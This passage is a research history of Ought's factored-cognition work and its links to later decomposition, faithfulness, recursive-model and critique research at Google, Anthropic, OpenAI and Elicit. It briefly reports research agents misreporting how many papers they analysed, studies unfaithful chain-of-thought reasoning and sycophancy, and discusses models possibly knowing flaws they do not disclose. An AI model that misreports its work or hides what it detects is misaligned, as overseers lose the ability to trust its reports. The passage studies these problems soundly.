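The clearest early link to other people's work on such programs is with Google. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, treat a program that calls a language model as a probabilistic program whose variables are pieces of text. For a question Q, a chain of thought T and an answer A, the probability of the answer is

p(A | Q) = Σ p(A | Q, T) p(T | Q),

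where the sum runs over every possible chain of thought. Nobody can compute that sum, but a program can sample several chains and choose the most common answer. It can also keep only those chains whose every step a verifier accepts, which puts step-checking into the same mathematics.

Stuhlmüller worked in probabilistic programming before Ought, and Dohan and colleagues thank him and ten other people for helpful discussions. The acknowledgement shows that they were in contact, but not which ideas he contributed. Their paper appeared two months before the Primer and ICE, so it can't have drawn on either release. Their aims also differed from his, since they hoped to tune their programs towards "end-to-end objectives", the kind of optimisation that Stuhlmüller and Byun had warned would blur the roles of the parts.

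Evidence of influence is weaker for the tools that became popular with developers. LangChain is a Python library for linking model calls, and Dust began as a service for designing and running language-model applications. Reppert and colleagues thank Harrison Chase, who created LangChain, and Stanislas Polu, who created Dust, for feedback on what to include in their paper. The paper lists both tools as earlier work. Chase and Polu therefore helped Ought, but the record does not show that either took a design from it.

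The same survey lists ReAct and Demonstrate-Search-Predict. ReAct alternates a model's written reasoning with actions such as a search. That pattern is basic to agent scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, sub-tasks and a control loop. Demonstrate-Search-Predict combines model calls with document retrieval. Their inclusion shows that Ought had read them, so any influence here ran from them to Ought. ICE attracted a modest following. By May 2025, 549 GitHub users had starred it and 68 had made their own copies, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Interactive Composition Explorer* page.

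### Anthropic's test of separate contexts

The strongest documented link is with Anthropic. In a July 2023 paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether splitting up a question makes a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to what actually produced its answer. They cite Stuhlmüller's 2018 talk, the Primer and *Iterated Decomposition*. Two of them, Ethan Perez and Jackson Kernion, had given feedback on *Iterated Decomposition*, and Perez set the direction of the Anthropic project. They also name several other decomposition methods in their related-work section, so the citations don't show that Ought was the only source.

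The team compared three ways for a model to reason before answering. The first was ordinary chain of thought. In the second, factored decomposition, the model wrote sub-questions, answered each in a fresh context that didn't contain the original question, and then used those answers to reach a conclusion. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it asked separately when each band had formed. The third, chain-of-thought decomposition, used the same question-and-answer format but kept everything in one context. Including it let the team separate the effect of asking sub-questions from the effect of hiding the rest of the problem.

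The experiments used a model related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets:

| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone planted a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy under biased prompts, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

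If adding a mistake to a model's reasoning doesn't change its answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. By this measure, most of the improvement came from the question-and-answer format, and the separate contexts added only about five points.

Using separate contexts made the model less susceptible to biased prompts. The last row averages two tests. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by 21.3 points with a chain of thought, by 29.1 with decomposition in one context and by 9.2 with factored decomposition. In the other, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "A", and accuracy fell little with any of the three methods, so almost all of the benefit comes from the first test. Factored decomposition leaves the user's suggestion out of the context for each sub-question, so the suggestion can't bias those answers directly, although it appears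 again in the final step.

Keeping context from the model has the same drawback here as for the judges in Ought's film-review experiment. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own, got no useful answer, and asked them again. In a further test, factored decomposition made the model less likely to agree with a user's stated opinions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count this as greater faithfulness, because the model had probably failed to ask questions that would reveal the user's views. Factored decomposition also lowered accuracy by about four points, and they left open whether training could remove that loss.

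### Recursive models and the 2018 workspace

By 2025, models could write the decomposition themselves while working on a task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that lets a model handle texts far longer than its context window. The software stores the text as a variable in a Python session and shows the model only the text's length, a short opening passage and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code to search the text, split it and call further models on the pieces, in a loop if necessary.

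This closely resembles Stuhlmüller's workspaces, with the variable as a pointer and each further call as a sub-question. But his budget capped the whole tree of sub-questions, while in the newer system each turn of the top-level model can launch any number of further calls. If that model's context window holds K tokens and each turn adds c tokens, it gets at most K/c turns, but a single turn could start thousands of calls.

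Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the delegation itself contributes. They used GPT-5 at the top and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls below it. One task was to answer questions from 1,000 documents, and another was to find all the pairs of entries in a dataset that met some condition. The scores, out of 100, were:

| Set-up | Document questions | Pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 0.1 |
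| Text stored outside the model, no further calls | 88.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 91.3 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 92.0 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 92.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 on its own scored zero on the first task because the documents didn't fit into its context window. Most of the gain there came from storing the text outside the model, and delegation added little. Delegation mattered much more for the questions about pairs, where the work grows with the square of the number of entries. Ought had been unable to show that deeper trees beat shallow ones. This result is some evidence that they can, though there were only 20 questions about pairs. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, malformed output and far higher token use.

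Another 2026 design, described in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, is even closer to the workspace. A model opens a local context for a sub-problem, solves it there and returns only the answer. At any moment it has access only to the context it is working in, much as each of Stuhlmüller's participants worked on a single question.

Stuhlmüller kept each context small so that people could inspect the reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues keep contexts small because models get worse as their prompts get longer. They measure success by final answers and cost, and present their method as an advance on coding agents, retrieval agents and systems that delegate to sub-agents. Omar Khattab had also co-written Demonstrate-Search-Predict, but Ought's survey shows only that Ought knew his work. This evidence shows that recursive language models resemble the workspace, but does not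 establish that the workspace influenced them.

### How Elicit works now

Elicit has also moved from steps fixed by its developers to steps chosen by a model. Elicit Reports, launched in February 2025, searched for papers, screened them and extracted data in a set order, and users could inspect and edit every intermediate step. By December, when it introduced a more flexible research agent, the company had concluded that this process was too narrow for questions that also depend on regulatory filings or company announcements (Elicit, 2025).

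Stuhlmüller and Byun explained the new design in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. They had asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When they asked how many papers the agents had analysed, the general-purpose models' replies showed that they hadn't done all 100. Stuhlmüller blamed training that rewards a convincing result rather than the process behind it.

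Elicit's agent decides what to do and writes a program in Elicit's own small programming language, for example to screen a list of papers and then extract the same data from each. Ordinary software runs the program, which guarantees that each step happens for every paper, even in a list of thousands. The model can still misread a paper, so its work needs checking.

The founders have also changed their minds about how to check a model's reasoning. Byun said they had learned from ICE that going through the steps in order is inefficient and doesn't scale. She now favours independent tests, such as whether the conclusions are consistent with each other and how much they change with the assumptions. Stuhlmüller suggested that a result could come with a "certificate" of sound reasoning that someone could check without having watched the process. He thought such certificates were still very underdeveloped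 outside mathematics.

In August 2026, Elicit announced a version of its agent with "process verification", along with its own benchmark for decisions in drug development. The agent's advice covered 76.7% of the considerations listed as important in the benchmark, against 68.8% for Claude Opus 5. The benchmark tests the reasoning in the advice as well as the final recommendation, but a coverage score doesn't show whether each step that led to the advice was sound.

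Very little of this is process supervision in the training sense. Elicit builds on other companies' models, which Stuhlmüller describes as trained on outcomes. He said that Elicit still does some fine-tuning, mainly to make large jobs efficient. Supervision of steps remains in the programs that the agent writes and in the records that people can check. As an example, Stuhlmüller described a model that draws conclusions about a paper's methods although the record shows that it never opened the methods section. He also expects the process to stay important for questions such as whether any published paper refutes a claim. If the answer is no, no single document can confirm it, so readers need to know how the search was done to trust the answer.

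## People who worked with Ought and their later alignment research

Ought's updates and team pages also show who could have taken its ideas into later work. By July 2018, Ought had hired Ben Rachbach to run operations, while contractors were building its software (Ought, 2018). Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber wrote Mosaic, a web app for trees of questions, and Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote Patchwork, a command-line version. Owain Evans and four other researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute collaborated on a separate project to predict people's considered judgements from their quick ones. Stuhlmüller spent about 400 hours on it, for what Ought called "relatively little scientific gain".

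By December, Ought (2018) had hired Derek Elkins as a research engineer, and William Saunders, a student at the University of Toronto, had visited. Ought had also run seven one-hour online sessions in which people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations tried factored cognition by splitting up reading-comprehension questions.

An early team page from Ought lists Evans and Paul Christiano as board members and collaborators. A later one, from about 2020, lists Evans as a member of both the staff and the board, and Eli Lifland as an intern.

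| Person | Relationship to Ought | Documented period |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Rachbach | Employee: operations, then experiments | 2018–2023 |
| Derek Elkins | Employee: research engineer | From November 2018 |
| William Saunders | Visiting student, then research intern | Visits from September 2018, intern from May 2019 |
| Jungwon Byun | Employee: chief operating officer | From June 2019 |
| Eli Lifland | Software engineering intern | About 2020 |
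| Owain Evans | Board member and collaborator, later also staff researcher | 2018–2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Board member, collaborator and donor | 2018–2023 |
| Ozzie Gooen, Ben Weinstein-Raun | Contractors: software | 2018 |
| Andrew Schreiber | Contractor: software | 2018–2020 |
| Ben Goldhaber | Contractor: relay experiments, then operations | 2018–2019 |

Ought announced in September 2023 that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit and that most of its staff had moved there (Ought, 2023). Its clearest links to alignment research elsewhere are through Saunders and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI.

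### Summarising whole books

OpenAI applied decomposition to much longer texts than any Ought had used in its experiments. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models from the GPT-3 family to summarise entire novels, although the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

Four of the seven authors had ties to Ought, though none appears on its staff lists. Christiano sat on its board and managed the OpenAI team with Jan Leike. In its 2019 update, Ought thanked Jeff Wu for helping it fine-tune GPT-2 and Long Ouyang for regular feedback on its experiments, and listed Nisan Stiennon as a donor.

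The method works from the bottom up. Software cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarises each in at most 128. The software then joins neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group. These two steps repeat until one summary is left. A novel of 130,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words, would give about 220 summaries at the first level, 18 at the second, three at the third and one at the top. At each level, the model's input also includes as many of the earlier summaries as will fit, to provide context from the story so far.

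People supervised the individual summaries, first by writing examples for the model to imitate and then by comparing pairs of its outputs. Those comparisons trained a reward model for reinforcement learning. People judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which at higher levels was a set of other summaries. As in Google DeepMind's later MONA method, the reward for one step did not depend on what happened afterwards, which here meant further up the tree.

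Splitting up the task made supervision much cheaper. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example, because someone would have had to read each book.

They tested the models on 40 popular books published in 2020 that were not in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from one step to the next. Training on every level of the tree did no better than training only on the first dozen or so passages of each book and their combined summary.

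Some of the errors came from the decomposition itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Ought's judges had made the same kind of mistake with the "kids" and "brats" in a film review. A harder case is love or resentment that builds slowly through details too minor to include in a chapter summary. Each summary may then meet the labellers' standard while the summary of the book misses a main theme, and checking the steps one by one wouldn't reveal the omission.

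Wu and colleagues describe their approach as "directly inspired by" two proposals from 2018, amplification and recursive reward modelling. In the second, Leike and others proposed training models that help people evaluate further models. Wu and colleagues cite Ought's film-review experiment only to support the point that nobody knew how far natural tasks can be split up. They also thank Saunders, among others, for support and for thinking about their research agenda.

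Their system used fixed code to decide where to split the book, so neither people nor the model had to find a good decomposition, which Ought had found to be the hardest part of the problem. The researchers also did not train a single model to do the whole task, as amplification would require. Their system is still the large-scale project most closely related to Ought's early work, and Reppert and colleagues at Ought later listed it as an example of process supervision.

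### Models that criticise answers

Saunders is the most direct link between Ought's staff and research at a large AI company. He was the first-named author of the film-review experiment, which Ought published in January 2020, and joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2021. There he worked on training models to point out flaws in answers, so that people could judge work they would struggle to check alone.

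In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used questions about a particular aspect of a text. In one example, a model that had to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, because the king was "Minecraft Steve".

In the main experiment, labellers had to find as many flaws as they could in such answers. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The answers came from a model, a person answering honestly, and the same person writing an answer with a deliberately hidden flaw. For the misleading answers, the writers recorded the flaw they had planted and later judged whether the labellers' critiques were valid.

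With help, labellers found about 50% more flaws:

| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written answers in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written answers, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques of misleading answers judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |

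Labellers might have just accepted whatever the model suggested, so the planted flaws are the strongest evidence. The nearly constant share of valid critiques is also evidence against the idea that they did so. But labellers with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and most of the additional criticisms across all the answers were minor.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model's critiques reveal everything it can detect. They had the model generate two answers and picked one of them in two ways. Let D be the average quality of the answer chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each contains a flaw. Let C be the average quality when the choice depends on the model's written critiques, which people check for validity and severity. The gap is

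D − C.

A positive gap means the model is better at detecting poor answers than at explaining to people what is wrong with them. The gap was positive for the summaries and showed no sign of shrinking as models grew. It was negative on two of the four artificial tasks, addition and reading comprehension. A positive gap does not necessarily mean that the model is withholding a flaw it has identified. For example, it might recognise the style of a labeller whose answers tend to be poor without identifying what is wrong with a particular answer.

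The summaries were also fairly easy to check. The task took people about ten minutes at most, and the critique model was trained on critiques written by the same pool of labellers. The experiment therefore did not test the kind of task that motivated the research, one beyond the evaluators' abilities.

The critique work at OpenAI resembles Saunders's earlier work at Ought in specific ways. When judges accepted false claims in the film-review experiment, they had usually failed to notice that evidence was missing. Rebuttals could contain only quotations, which can't easily show that something is absent, so Ought's team proposed allowing written explanations. The critiques at OpenAI were written explanations, and most of them pointed out something that a summary had left out. The 2022 paper appears to cite the film-review study among several experiments with "generally mixed results", and it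 thanks Evans and Christiano. It doesn't present critiques as a fix for Ought's problem.

The critiques paper continues one part of Ought's programme, the search for ways people can evaluate experts who know more than they do. Its labellers judged finished answers and could read the source text, so it isn't process supervision. Outcome supervision works well when people can tell good outputs from bad ones, and Reppert and colleagues cited the paper in 2023 as support for the view that people can do this on simpler tasks.

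### Careers that went elsewhere

Saunders soon moved from critiques to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as he describes under the name William_S. He worked on using language models to explain a model's internal features, then managed a team of four whose work led to a tool called the transformer debugger. He resigned in February 2024 and testified before a US Senate subcommittee that September. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) draws on his three years at OpenAI. He later joined METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but METR's *William Saunders* page now lists him as former staff.

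His interpretability work tries to reveal the hidden computation that Stuhlmüller and Byun had wanted to limit. The concern is similar, but factored cognition makes reasoning visible by controlling what each step receives, while interpretability involves looking for it inside an already trained network.

Evans had worked on Ought's themes for several years. His CV lists a report on predicting human judgements, with Stuhlmüller and others, and another, with Saunders and Stuhlmüller, on machine-learning projects that would test amplification (Evans, 2020). His later research has examined how fine-tuning a model on one set of examples changes its behaviour on others. This addresses a risk that Ought also worried about, that a system may learn something other than what its trainers intended, but it doesn't involve splitting up problems or supervising steps. In January 2026 Apollo Research, an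 AI safety organisation that he advises, listed him as director of Truthful AI.

Lifland went into forecasting, which also interested Ought. LessWrong's *Ought* page lists a November 2020 post by Byun on automating reasoning about the future, and forecasting was a leading example in Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay. But forecasting doesn't depend on factored cognition, and an internship at Ought is weak evidence that it set the direction of Lifland's career.

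Christiano also changed direction. In 2021 he co-wrote a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answer. Saunders and colleagues cite that report when they admit that critiques won't help if a model can't put a flaw into words. Christiano then worked on "heuristic arguments", a more mathematical approach to alignment. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* credits him with useful ideas, including amplification, but expresses scepticism about the heuristic arguments work because progress in deep learning has come mostly from experiments.

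### Did Ought change people or attract them?

Most of these people were already interested in decomposition when they came to Ought. Christiano had proposed amplification, and he gave Ought an early grant alongside $525,000 from Open Philanthropy, a funder he advised. In February 2020, Ought (2020) announced a further $900,000 from him. Stiennon had also donated, explaining that he saw factored cognition as "a promising way to attack the AI alignment problem". Saunders began collaborating with Ought on machine learning for amplification while still a visiting student. Evans, like Stuhlmüller, had a doctorate from MIT and had worked there on cognitive science and probabilistic programming.

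In his 2019 appeal for Ought, Christiano likewise gave a reason for supporting it, calling it one of the most promising projects in AI alignment. If Ought attracted people who already shared its views, they would be expected to make such statements, so the statements don't show that it changed anyone's mind.

People could also acquire these interests outside Ought. Leike held no listed role there, yet he helped manage the book project and co-wrote the critiques paper. Both papers list amplification and recursive reward modelling as background. OpenAI would probably have done the book project without Ought, since Christiano helped manage it and the method adapts his proposal. Ought's main documented contribution was to show that decomposition might not work on natural tasks.

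The critiques paper is a better candidate for influence, because selection explains why Saunders wanted to work on the problem but not what he learned from two rounds of experiments at Ought. There he helped devise strategies for judges facing a malicious expert, then analysed why judges accepted false claims about films. At OpenAI he helped design a study in which people had to catch deliberately misleading answers. He also kept in touch with Stuhlmüller, and in April 2022 they announced a prize for alignment research tasks, two months before the critiques paper came out.

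Saunders could also have learned to test people against misleading arguments from work on debate. In debate, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, two AI systems argue before a human judge, who has to work out which one is right. Ouyang, another author of the critiques paper, had worked on debate, and Saunders co-wrote a report on it with Christiano and others in 2020, although by then he had already been running such tests at Ought.
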